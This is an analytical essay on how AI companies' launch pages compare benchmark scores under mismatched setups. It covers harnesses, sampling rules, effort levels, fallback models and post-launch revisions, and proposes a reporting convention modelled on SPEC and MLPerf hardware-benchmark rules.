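| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in the nano-agent harness and by half a point in R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, so they would naturally have chosen that harness to test both models and could have reported a near tie in good faith. Temperature also affects the two models differently. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview drops from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 stays at about 64%. Testing both at temperature 0 would therefore put DeepSWE-preview at a disadvantage, even though using the same setting looks fair.

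OpenAI's footnotes to the Astra table describe several cases where models were tested under unequal conditions. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Astra had extra instructions similar to those it gets in Codex, such as to avoid unnecessary test files and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't optimise them for the benchmark, and Astra still scored 0.2 points below Claude Fable 5 on the main set. How Claude would have scored with comparable instructions is unknown. On the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models, though it says this had little effect because they work quickly.

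OpenAI also noticed that a 300-turn limit had lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a newer hacking test (June–August 2026), to 5.5%. Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. People who know a model well are more likely to investigate a suspiciously low score, and a company testing a rival's model has less reason to do so.

An automatic search with the same budget for every model removes some of this advantage because it doesn't rely on an engineer's familiarity with any of the models, but some models may still benefit more than others. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a search budget of up to 6.5 million tokens. On maths questions, the shortlisted prompts raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score from 24.9% to 30.2%, while Yi-1.5 scored 19.3%, slightly below the 19.6% it got with its default prompt. A different search method might have suited Yi-1.5 better.

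Ideally, each developer would tune its own model within a stated budget, and an independent tester would run the final test. A company that has to test a rival's model alone can instead report the higher of its own measurement of the rival's score and the rival's published best score. If the two scores are equally good estimates with a standard deviation of 1 point, this overstates the rival's score by about 0.6 points on average, which puts the company making the claim at a disadvantage.

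## Judging what a launch document discloses

Most readers can't rerun a benchmark to check whether a comparison was fair. They have the launch page, its footnotes and usually a system card, a longer document in which the company describes the model's testing and safety. These are often enough to catch a mismatch in test setups if the reader asks the same questions about each score being compared.

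### The check

1. Who ran the test: the company, its rival, the benchmark's maker or an outside evaluator?
2. Which version of the model took it, and can customers use that version?
3. How many attempts did the model get at each task?
4. What rule turned the attempts into a score: an average, a vote, any success, or a pick by another program?
5. Which harness and tools did the model have?
6. Which effort level did it run at, and with what limits on tokens, turns or time?
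7. Which tasks did the score cover, from which version of the benchmark, and what happened to tasks the model refused?
8. Do the footnotes answer these questions for the rival's column too?

A company knows its own setup better than anyone else's, so the missing details tend to be about the rival's setup. Without them, readers can't credit the lead to the model, though the omission doesn't prove that the test was unfair. Looking up the rival's score in a second launch document often helps. If one model has two different scores under the same benchmark name, the setups probably differed.

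### Launches from 2024 to early 2026

In March 2024, Anthropic's table for Claude 3 listed Gemini Ultra's MMLU score as 83.7%, although Google had launched Ultra three months earlier with a score of 90.0%. Both scores come from Google's technical report, and Anthropic used the one that matched its own "5-shot" label. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% with that setup, about three points above Ultra's 5-shot score and three below the 90.0%. Anthropic's choice was the fairer one, though it also favored Opus. Opus's lead over GPT-4's published 86.4% was only 0.4 points, or about one standard error.

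The same table listed Opus's 95.0% on GSM8K, labeled "0-shot CoT", beside Ultra's 94.4%, labeled "Maj1@32". Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 samples and Opus's from a single attempt, so the mismatch worked against Anthropic's own model. Readers could see the difference from the labels. In a footnote, Anthropic also acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 with optimised prompts.

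In February 2025, xAI published a chart of AIME maths competition scores in which Grok 3's bars had an extra section showing its score from the consensus of 64 samples. The chart included no such section for OpenAI's o3-mini.

By June 2025, Google DeepMind was publishing methodology notes with its Gemini 2.5 Pro benchmark table, which separated "single attempt" from "multiple attempts" scores. In the notes, Google named the public leaderboards behind several rows, gave the date range of the LiveCodeBench coding problems, and marked results that covered only text problems. It also warned that it had moved to a harder version of MRCR, a test of finding information in long texts, so the new scores weren't comparable with its earlier ones.

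A note on how many attempts a model was given doesn't establish which model was tested. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* points out that the Deep Think in Google's app was not the model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google called the public model a "variation" of it, so customers who bought access because of the medal got a related but different model.

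Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with two scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 pushes coding SOTA, but its physics intuition still lags* (Buntz, 2025) reports 77.2% for the standard run and 82% with "parallel test-time compute", in which the model makes several attempts side by side and the software submits one. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the software threw out attempts that broke the project's existing tests, and a scoring model chose among the rest. That answers questions 3 and 4 fairly well, except for the number of attempts. The 77.2% is the right figure to compare with a rival's single-run score.

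Models can also get the same score with different access to tools. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the 2025 AIME without tools. Gemini 3 Pro matched that score only when it could run code, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025), and scored 95.0% without code.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) shows why question 4 needs its own line. Its scores on a quantum physics benchmark are "pass@8 for all models", while its chemistry olympiad scores are averages over eight runs. Both use eight runs, but pass@8 needs only one success among them, so it can give a much higher score. Google disclosed that it applied pass@8 to rival models too, so the physics comparison is better matched than its 2023 MMLU headline. It also disclosed that Gemini marked the answers, so the grading may have favored the style of Gemini models.

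### When another model answers

Question 7 became harder in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. When these block a request, an older Claude model may answer instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that asterisks in Anthropic's launch table mark the benchmarks on which Fable scored slightly lower than Mythos because Claude Opus 4.8 had answered some of the questions.

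*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, and that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had replied. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to another model was 100%, so a score labeled "Fable 5" would have measured only that other model.

Testers have dealt with blocked questions in at least five ways. The last column shows the score for a hypothetical model that gets 80% right on the questions it answers, has 10% of its questions blocked, and has a substitute that gets half of the blocked questions right.

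| Treatment of blocked questions | Where testers used it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam | 80% |
| Count the substitute's answers | Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional | 77% |
| Count them as wrong | Fable 5 on AutomationBench | 72% |
| Test the version with fewer safeguards | Fable 5 and 5.1 on ExploitGym | 80%, if the blocked questions are no harder |
| Leave the model out | Fable 5 and 5.1 on LifeSciBench | None |

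Vellum, a software company, reports the AutomationBench rule from Anthropic's table. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra uses the second, fourth and fifth treatments, with a footnote for each. Each treatment is defensible. Someone buying Fable gets the substitute's answers, so a measure of typical use should count them. A claim about the underlying model should instead use a Mythos score or drop the same questions from both columns. But the Fable column mixes these different quantities under one heading.

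### OpenAI's footnotes and changing figures

OpenAI's September 2026 page does unusually well on question 8. Several of its footnotes concern only Claude's scores, including two about tests that Anthropic had modified. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI used Claude scores that the benchmark's makers had obtained with the official settings instead of scores based on Anthropic's modified tasks and marking. On BenchCAD, a design benchmark, it kept Claude scores that reflect three modifications and referred readers to Anthropic's system card for details. Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD has no such note, so its 11.6-point lead over Fable 5.1 may be based on scores from slightly different versions of the test.

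The page also changed after OpenAI first published it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune, beginning with one from 2:23 p.m. Eastern time on September 3. OpenAI withdrew the page soon after publishing it, for reasons it said were unrelated to the benchmarks, and the version most people could open later that afternoon had different numbers. The last column below comes from a copy dated September 5.

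| Score | First version | Changed to | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
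| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

The changes don't all favor OpenAI's new model. Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on HealthBench Professional, and Claude Opus 5 gained 1.9. But for part of launch day, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was about 20 points instead of 10. According to Forlini, Fable's score was 83% when the article appeared on September 4. Either OpenAI changed the score again within a day, or Forlini took the number from Sol's column, which is next to Fable's.

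OpenAI said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Noise is a plausible explanation for the 0.2-point change on Terminal-Bench, but a less convincing one for FrontierMath. The FrontierMath percentages fit a set of 41 problems, which would make Fable's drop four problems, or nearly ten points. Noise also doesn't explain why a published score for a rival's model fell and then returned to exactly its old value, but switching between two sources or two runs would.

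The hallucination rates fell together and rose together, which suggests that the questions or the marking changed, because bad luck in one model's run wouldn't move the other model's score. Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details" about this internal test in Astra's system card, not even the number of questions. That number matters because the difference between 4.2% and 2% is about 1.3 standard errors with 200 questions, which could easily be luck, but more than six with 5,000. Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun a test under new conditions, and that better numbers help its marketing.

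OpenAI gave two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench scores. It told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. By September 5, it had restored the 5.5%, with the footnote in which it attributes the score to the 300-turn limit, which doesn't apply to customers. Both explanations may be true, in which case neither score measures typical use. The benchmark has 20 vulnerabilities, and 5.5% of 20 is 1.1, so the score must involve repeated runs or partial credit, but OpenAI doesn't specify which in the footnote.

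Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version, harness, compute limits and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could have done this in a few lines, which would have shown whether "fixes" meant correcting a typo, replacing a rival's score or picking a better run.

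Companies already log corrections in their system cards. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a September 22 entry revising HealthBench scores that came from a misconfigured test. The log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a correction made two days after publication, which says the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, came from "high effort", not "max effort". Launch pages get far more readers, and their old numbers remain in press coverage. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, for example, has the superseded 57.7% for Terminal-Bench and the 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI later replaced with 99.9%.

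### The newest launches

Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4, its next major launch, has a column for notes, some of them useful, such as "Offline subset" for a computer-use test. An "(AA)" after some benchmark names seems to mean that the scores come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which would answer question 1 for every model in the row. But the table doesn't give the number of attempts or the effort levels, and Google left out some footnotes when it reused a rival's scores. For example, the table lists GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym, the score OpenAI published, without OpenAI's note about removing the time limit.

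Looking up the same score in several launches is revealing here. GPT-6 Astra has three scores on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work at the command line:

| Where the score appears | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon's lead, at 64.8% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch page, September | 64.6% | 0.2 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 page | 63.3% | 1.5 |
| Report on the Claude Fable 5.2 launch, November | 68.1% | −3.3 |

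The third score comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Carbon is barely ahead of Astra or clearly behind it, depending on the document. Fable 5.1's score varies even more, with 52.6% on OpenAI's page and 43.3% on Google's. How each company treated blocked questions might explain some of that gap, since Fable's safeguards cover most biology research, but neither company gives enough detail to check.

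The version of the benchmark can matter as much as the setup. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines several tests. OpenAI's September table used version 4.1.1, on which Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra 65.7 to 61.2. Google used version 5.0, on which Astra leads 57 to 49. Both tables print the version number, so a reader can at least see that these are different tests.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Mythos 5.2 scored the 74.6% that put Anthropic ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for that version. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it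 if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. On RoboDojo, a robotics simulation, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's text, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, specifies that the other frontier models ran "on the same harness". That phrase answers most of question 5, but Hindustan Times left it out when it printed the scores.

OpenAI followed on November 17 with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its opening claims include a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 "at just 5% of the cost" on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The sentence doesn't give effort levels or task counts, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) does. Astra ran at "xhigh" effort on all 122 tasks. Fable ran at its maximum effort and has a score for only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks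 on which a fallback model had taken over.

The missing tasks can't explain the lead. If *A* is Astra's average over all 122 tasks and *A*₉ its average over the nine, its lead on the 113 shared tasks is

5.5 + 9(*A* − *A*₉)/113.

Astra's lead falls to zero only if it scored 69 points higher on the nine tasks than it did overall. The earlier Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table and 73.1% on version 1.1 of the exam in Google's, so the new one's overall score must be above 60%, and a 69-point difference would put its score on the nine tasks above 100%. With an overall average of 65% and a perfect score on the nine tasks, Astra would still lead by 2.7 points.

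The cost claim is much weaker. Maximum effort is usually the most expensive setting, and Anthropic's Vending-Bench correction shows that it doesn't always give a Claude model its best score. If Fable 5.2 scores nearly as well at a much cheaper setting, using that setting would raise the 5% figure a lot. A fair cost comparison would use the cheapest setting at which each model reaches a given score.

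Outside tests also give a different order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores as 62 for Astra and 65 for Fable, with each model at its highest effort. This ranking doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about one exam, but it is a reason not to read that claim as a general ranking.

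### What has improved since 2023

Google's launch page for Gemini in December 2023 had one vague note about rival models' prompts. A current launch page is likely to identify some outside testers, mark subsets and benchmark versions, and include footnotes that affect how to read the rival's scores. System cards have dated corrections, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a section for them from the start. Customers can also use many of the tested models within days, whereas almost nobody outside Google could try Gemini Ultra at launch.

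Effort levels are the largest remaining gap in disclosure. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, so readers know how it chose the score but not which setting produced it, how many settings it tried or what the run cost. The same information is usually missing for rivals' models, where it matters more because the company making the claim may have copied a score from a leaderboard without knowing these details. Reporting the settings takes little space. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page by the outside evaluator Vals AI, lists the effort level ("max"), the limit of 128,000 output tokens and the use of default sampling settings, and gives a margin of error for most scores.

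Even with complete footnotes about the published runs, readers wouldn't know how many runs a company made before choosing the one it published, or whether it would have rechecked a rival's suspiciously low score as carefully as its own.

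## Reporting both kinds of score: rules from hardware testing and rules for AI models

Computer makers faced a similar problem long before AI companies did, because an engineer can often make a test program run faster without improving the machine. Two industry groups, SPEC and MLCommons, responded by separating ordinary results from tuned ones and restricting what companies may claim about either. Tests of AI models have no equivalent system, but most of the parts for one already exist.

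### Base and peak scores in SPEC CPU

A group of workstation makers founded SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, in 1988. Its SPEC CPU benchmark times a computer on demanding programs, and the 2026 version has 52 programs in four suites. SPEC supplies the programs as source code. The tester uses a compiler to turn the code into machine instructions, and the compiler's settings, called flags, affect how fast the programs run. The compiler and its flags play roughly the same part in a computer's score as the prompt and harness do in a model's.

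For the base score, a tester must build all programs in the same suite and programming language with the same compiler and the same flags. For the peak score, the tester can choose different flags for each program. The tester can also let the compiler use measurements from a practice run to speed a program up. The practice run has to use separate training data, much as Google set its CoT@32 threshold on validation questions. SPEC intends the base score to show what users get if they care about speed but don't want to spend time tuning each program.

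To score a program, the tester divides a reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. The score for a suite is the geometric mean of these ratios,

(*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The tester runs each program three times and uses the median, or runs it twice and uses the slower run. If run times follow a normal distribution, using the slower of two runs biases the result against the tester by about 0.56 standard deviations. Reporting the highest of several scores, as OpenAI does for Astra, biases the result in the tester's favor.

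SPEC (2022) lists both scores for a server with Intel chips, which ran the ten programs of an older suite:

| Program | Base | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| perlbench (runs Perl scripts) | 4.84 | 5.22 |
| gcc (a compiler) | 7.88 | 8.27 |
| x264 (compresses video) | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Seven other programs | 3.20 to 18.2 | Same as base |
| Overall | 8.48 | 8.63 |

The tester tuned only three programs for peak and reused the base results for the other seven. The peak score was 1.8% higher overall, and the page lists the flags used for both scores.

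Base differs from a common-setup score because each company, not SPEC, picks the compiler and flags, and may try many combinations first. The flags then have to stay the same for every program, which stops the company from tuning for each test, but they can differ from one company's machine to another's. A similar rule for AI would have let OpenAI run GPT-6 Astra with retained reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, provided it used the same settings for every benchmark in its launch table. The conventional 5-shot MMLU prompt, by contrast, stays the same from model to model, which stops a company from choosing a setup that suits its own model.

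### What a company must disclose and what it may claim

SPEC requires enough detail for someone else to reproduce a public result. The tester has to supply the configuration file, the hardware and software versions, every setting that differs from the default, and an explanation of the flags. SPEC marks a result invalid if the explanation is missing. If someone later discovers a feature that affects speed, the tester has to update the publication.

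SPEC also lets a company publish results for a system that hasn't shipped, but all the parts must be generally available within three months. If the company learns that the finished product will be more than 1.75% slower than the published result, it has to republish. A three-month limit might not have blocked Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, but a republishing rule like SPEC's would have required Google to publish a new score if the released version did noticeably worse.

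Public claims must include the base score and may also include the peak score. Under the run rules, a company that publishes a peak score outside SPEC's website may supply the base score on request, but SPEC's fair-use rules, which take precedence, list base as a required metric. The exception is an estimated peak score, which can appear without a base estimate.

SPEC requires a company that compares its results with a rival's to state the basis for the comparison, the source of the data, and the date it retrieved them. The company can't compare scores from different benchmarks or from different major versions of one benchmark. It must label each estimate beside the number, and a footnote at the bottom of the page isn't enough. The labelling rule covers only estimates, but its reasoning applies equally to Google's launch graphic, which disclosed the mismatch in prompts only in a small note.

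SPEC's fair-use rules include an example close to the Gemini case. A fictional company, ACME, divides scores by each machine's cooling needs, but "inexplicably" uses base scores for some machines and peak scores for others. SPEC treats this as a violation, partly because it could lead a reasonable reader to a false conclusion. Google likewise put a tuned score for Ultra beside an ordinary score for GPT-4. However, SPEC has no separate ban on comparing peak with base. It protects readers by requiring companies to print base scores, state the basis for comparison and avoid misleading people.

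### MLPerf's Closed and Open divisions

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that compare how fast different hardware and software can train or run AI models. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, entries in the Closed division must use the same model as the official reference version, which makes the comparison "apples-to-apples". In the Open division, a company can use a different model or retrain the original. A smaller model could produce answers much faster on the same chips, so an Open result may reveal little about the hardware.

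MLCommons publishes separate results tables for the two divisions and also sorts entries by availability. "Available" systems can be bought or rented, "Preview" systems should be available by about the next round, and the last category is for research and internal systems. When Gemini Ultra launched, it would have belonged in one of the last two categories, while GPT-4 would have been "Available".

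Companies can publicly compare Open and Closed results only if they explain the differences. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* requires any difference in division, version, availability or number of chips to appear in the main text, table or figure. The company must also identify every way the Open result would fail to qualify as Closed. Under a similar rule, Google's launch graphic would have needed a line listing every way CoT@32 differed from GPT-4's 5-shot test.

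A company can also publish a result that MLCommons hasn't reviewed, but it has to put the word "unverified" next to the score.

### Enforcement and its limits

SPEC assumes that testers are honest and doesn't employ an independent auditor. It enforces its rules through its licence, which binds anyone who publishes a result. Other members review results before they appear on SPEC's website. A company can skip this review by publishing elsewhere, but any member can then ask for the raw file from the run. The company has ten working days to provide it, and the details then become public. In SPEC's example, Company A claims a score of 1,000, and the file shows that it needed 50 chips. Company B can then advertise that its machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

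MLPerf relies even more on rivals to check results. Under the rules MLCommons used in 2024, every company that enters a round has to review at least one other company's entry, and can object by pointing to particular lines of code. The companies discuss each objection and vote if they can't agree. They can vote on their own entries because their competitors can do the same. If the others reject a company's attempt to fix a problem, they can move its result to the Open division or have it withdrawn. Members can also object after publication, and MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated.

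MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, which lets it impose separate penalties for false advertising. A company has three business days to take down a claim that breaks the MLCommons guidelines. MLCommons can also publicly correct the claim, bar the company from future rounds or, if the company keeps breaking the rules, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

Even so, SPEC failed to catch a large case for more than a year. It bans "benchmark specials", which speed up a benchmark program but wouldn't help ordinary software. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that versions of Intel's compiler from 2022 and early 2023 used advance knowledge of one SPEC program, xalancbmk, to make it run faster. SPEC attached a warning to more than 2,600 results, including the one for the server in the table above. SPEC first published that result in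 September 2022, and the page carried the warning by January 2024.

The reported gain was up to 9% on the overall integer score. That score is a geometric mean of ten programs, so if only xalancbmk got faster, a 9% gain means it ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4). Requiring a base score didn't prevent this either, because the server's tester used the same compiler for base and peak and reused the base run of xalancbmk for peak, so any unfair gain went into both scores. A hidden gain of 9% would also be five times the 1.8% difference between the server's base and peak scores, so the "base" and "peak" labels would have drawn attention to the smaller effect.

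SPEC's more detailed 2026 rules allow a company to clear a suspected special by showing that the same method speeds up an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. François Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 harnesses makes a similar distinction.

In MLPerf, a company can improve its position within the rules by choosing which tests to enter. The Decoder reports that in one round AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the large model on which its rival Nvidia had its strongest results, and entered a video model only in the Open division. AMD also cited a result from after the deadline that put its chip at 108% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, and noted that MLCommons hadn't verified it. In another round, AMD described Open results as meeting all the requirements of the Closed division. That may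 be true, but readers have to take AMD's word for it, whereas rivals check Closed entries against those requirements.

### Existing standards for AI models

The US government's most relevant document is AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for testing language models on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft's three parts cover defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems.

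Putting the objective first is sensible because a tester has to decide between a common-setup score and a best-effort score before choosing a prompt. But the practices are voluntary, which makes them closer to advice on good laboratory work than to SPEC's rules on advertising, and no company has to report either score.

Other organisations began using the draft within months. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, referred readers of its best-practice document to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents, including harness design. The network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help when a launch table is misleading even though each test in it is sound.

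The NIST centre responsible for the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In November 2026 the centre asked for comments on a different draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much an AI model helps a person beyond what they already know.

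OLMES, the standard by Gu and colleagues, is much more specific about the setup. It covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and fixes the wording of the prompt, the five worked examples and the method for extracting the answer. The Allen Institute for AI developed OLMES and uses it to test its OLMo models. The standard suits models that can supply probabilities for each answer, and does not cover agents or their harnesses.

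OLMES also has a rule for models that can't yet handle lettered options. The tester runs each benchmark both with lettered options and with each answer scored separately as a continuation of the question, then reports the higher score. Under this rule, a tester using the ARC Challenge results from Biderman and colleagues would compare Mistral-7B's 72.4% with letters to Falcon-7B's 40.2% without. Picking the higher score is technically a best-effort search, but every model gets the same two setups, so the result works as a common-setup score. OLMES has no rule for reporting a company's own best-effort score.

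Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, is a shared file format for test results. A record can include who ran the test, which model they tested, where the score came from and what settings they used. One database could then hold the different MMLU scores that Hugging Face found for LLaMA-65B without the scores seeming to contradict each other. Researchers can convert existing results into the format, but companies don't have to use it.

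The format can store ordinary and best-effort scores, but it doesn't require either kind or restrict how people compare them. Google could have filed a complete record for Ultra's CoT@32 score and another for GPT-4's 5-shot score, and still put them side by side in its launch graphic. ARC Prize's two labeled results for ARC-AGI-3 come closer to SPEC's system, but they cover only one benchmark.

### A convention for reporting two scores

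The following convention is a synthesis of these parts, not an existing standard:

1. Every model in a comparison has a common-setup score. The company publishes the exact prompt or harness, the model version, the effort level, the date and the name of the tester.
2. A best-effort score is optional. If a company reports one, it includes the number of samples per question, the rule for combining them, the data used for tuning, the number of setups tried, and the compute and cost of the final run.
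3. A company doesn't subtract a common-setup score from a best-effort score or present the difference as a lead.
4. The rival's best-effort score comes from the same procedure with the same budget for tuning. Otherwise, its entry is "not run".
5. A dated log lists every change to a score and the reason for it.

The first two rules follow SPEC's division between base and peak scores, except that the common setup is the same for every model, as in OLMES. If a tester can run a model at several compute budgets, plotting the score at each would be more useful than reporting a single best-effort score.

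Rule 3 is stricter than anything in the SPEC or MLPerf rules, which allow mixed comparisons if the company explains them. An explanation can help hardware buyers who read technical reports before spending millions, but it is less likely to help people who see a launch graphic, which is shared without the text around it. Under rule 3, a company can still print all the scores, but in separate rows.

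The fourth rule puts "not run" in an empty cell, which removes the temptation to fill it with whatever score the rival has published. "Not run" is more informative than a number from a different test, even if it may look lazy. It also signals that the rival's common-setup score may not be its limit.

The last rule is based on MLCommons' change log and the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic already keep in their system cards. A log on OpenAI's launch page for Astra could have explained the temporary drop in Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score.

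A table can also have a row for typical use. The entry would usually be "not measured", but customers would at least know that neither of the other rows predicts what they will get.

### The MMLU table Google could have printed

With the scores that Google and Microsoft published in December 2023, the completed table looks like this:

| MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common setup: 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's test) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
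| Best effort: CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | Ultra by 2.75 points |
| Best effort: Medprompt+ | Not run | 90.10% | None |
| Typical use | Not measured | Not measured | None |

The 3.64-point lead in Google's graphic does not belong in this table because it is Ultra's score in the second row minus GPT-4's in the first.

The first row doesn't quite meet rule 1, because its two scores come from different testers. Google could have fixed this by running GPT-4 with Google's own 5-shot prompt. Using Google's greedy scores for both models instead would make the common-setup result a tie. So the published numbers justify little confidence in GPT-4's 2.7-point lead, but they give no support for an Ultra lead under an ordinary setup.

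The details required by rule 2 are patchier:

| Detail | CoT@32 | Medprompt+ |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 32 chains of thought and one direct answer | 20 reasoned answers, ten direct answers and one screening call |
| Data used for tuning | MMLU's validation questions, to set the threshold | Results on MMLU topics where the older method did badly |
| Setups tried | Not published | Three versions published, total unknown |
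| Compute and cost | Not published | Number of calls only |
| Version of GPT-4 | Not published | November 2023 release |

Despite these gaps, the 2.75-point lead is informative, because Google used the same procedure for both models. Microsoft's 90.10% has no counterpart for Ultra.

A looser version of Rule 4 could let each company choose its own procedure within a shared budget, but a fair budget has to cover the search for a setup as well as the final run, and neither company published its search effort. Rule 4 may still seem too strict about Medprompt+, because a best-effort score is supposed to come from whichever setup works best for each model, and the two procedures used a similar number of calls per question (33 and 31). But the two scores are so close that the looser rule would produce a tie anyway.

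With these figures, Google could have written: "On MMLU, Gemini Ultra scores 90.0% and GPT-4 scores 87.3% when both use our 32-sample procedure, with a threshold tuned for each model. With a standard five-example prompt, Ultra scores 83.7%, and OpenAI reports 86.4% for GPT-4."

Reporting this way, Google could still have announced the highest MMLU score in its table and a clear win under one demanding procedure. But its advertised lead would have shrunk by about a quarter, and it would have had to admit a loss under the usual prompt and soften its claim about human experts.

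When Microsoft replied the following week, Google could have added a dated entry to the log with GPT-4's 90.10% and the words "Ultra not run". Readers who found the launch page months later would then have known that GPT-4 had matched Ultra's score under another setup.

### Objections to the convention

#### Cost

A common-setup score on a multiple-choice exam is cheap. With the prompt lengths assumed earlier and OpenAI's price for Astra, the 14,042 direct answers would cost about $110, while 32 chains per question would cost about $8,100. Best-effort scores are optional, so a small company could leave them out.

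Cost is a more serious problem for agent benchmarks. ARC Prize's cheapest run of Astra in the Standard harness cost $26,098, and a launch table may have twenty benchmarks and half a dozen models. Hardware companies solve this problem by testing their own products and quoting their rivals' results. If six AI companies with one model each did the same in an agreed setup, they would pay for six runs per benchmark instead of the 36 needed for every company to test every model.

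That saving depends on trust, so an outsider would need to check some of the scores by rerunning the tests. When Mai and Liang retested MMLU, all eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported. A published common setup makes such checks easier because a difference in scores can no longer come from an unknown prompt.

#### Models that can't run the common setup

Some programs won't compile on some machines without a special flag, so SPEC has long allowed "portability flags" even in base scores. A committee must approve each flag, and normally does so only if the program can't run correctly without it. SPEC also requires the same fix wherever the same problem occurs.

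The equivalent rule for AI models would cover failures like GPT-5.4's on SecEval. The tester would raise the token limit for every model and record the change. If no neutral fix exists, the tester should report "could not run" and give the reason, because a zero would suggest that the model had tried the questions and got them wrong.

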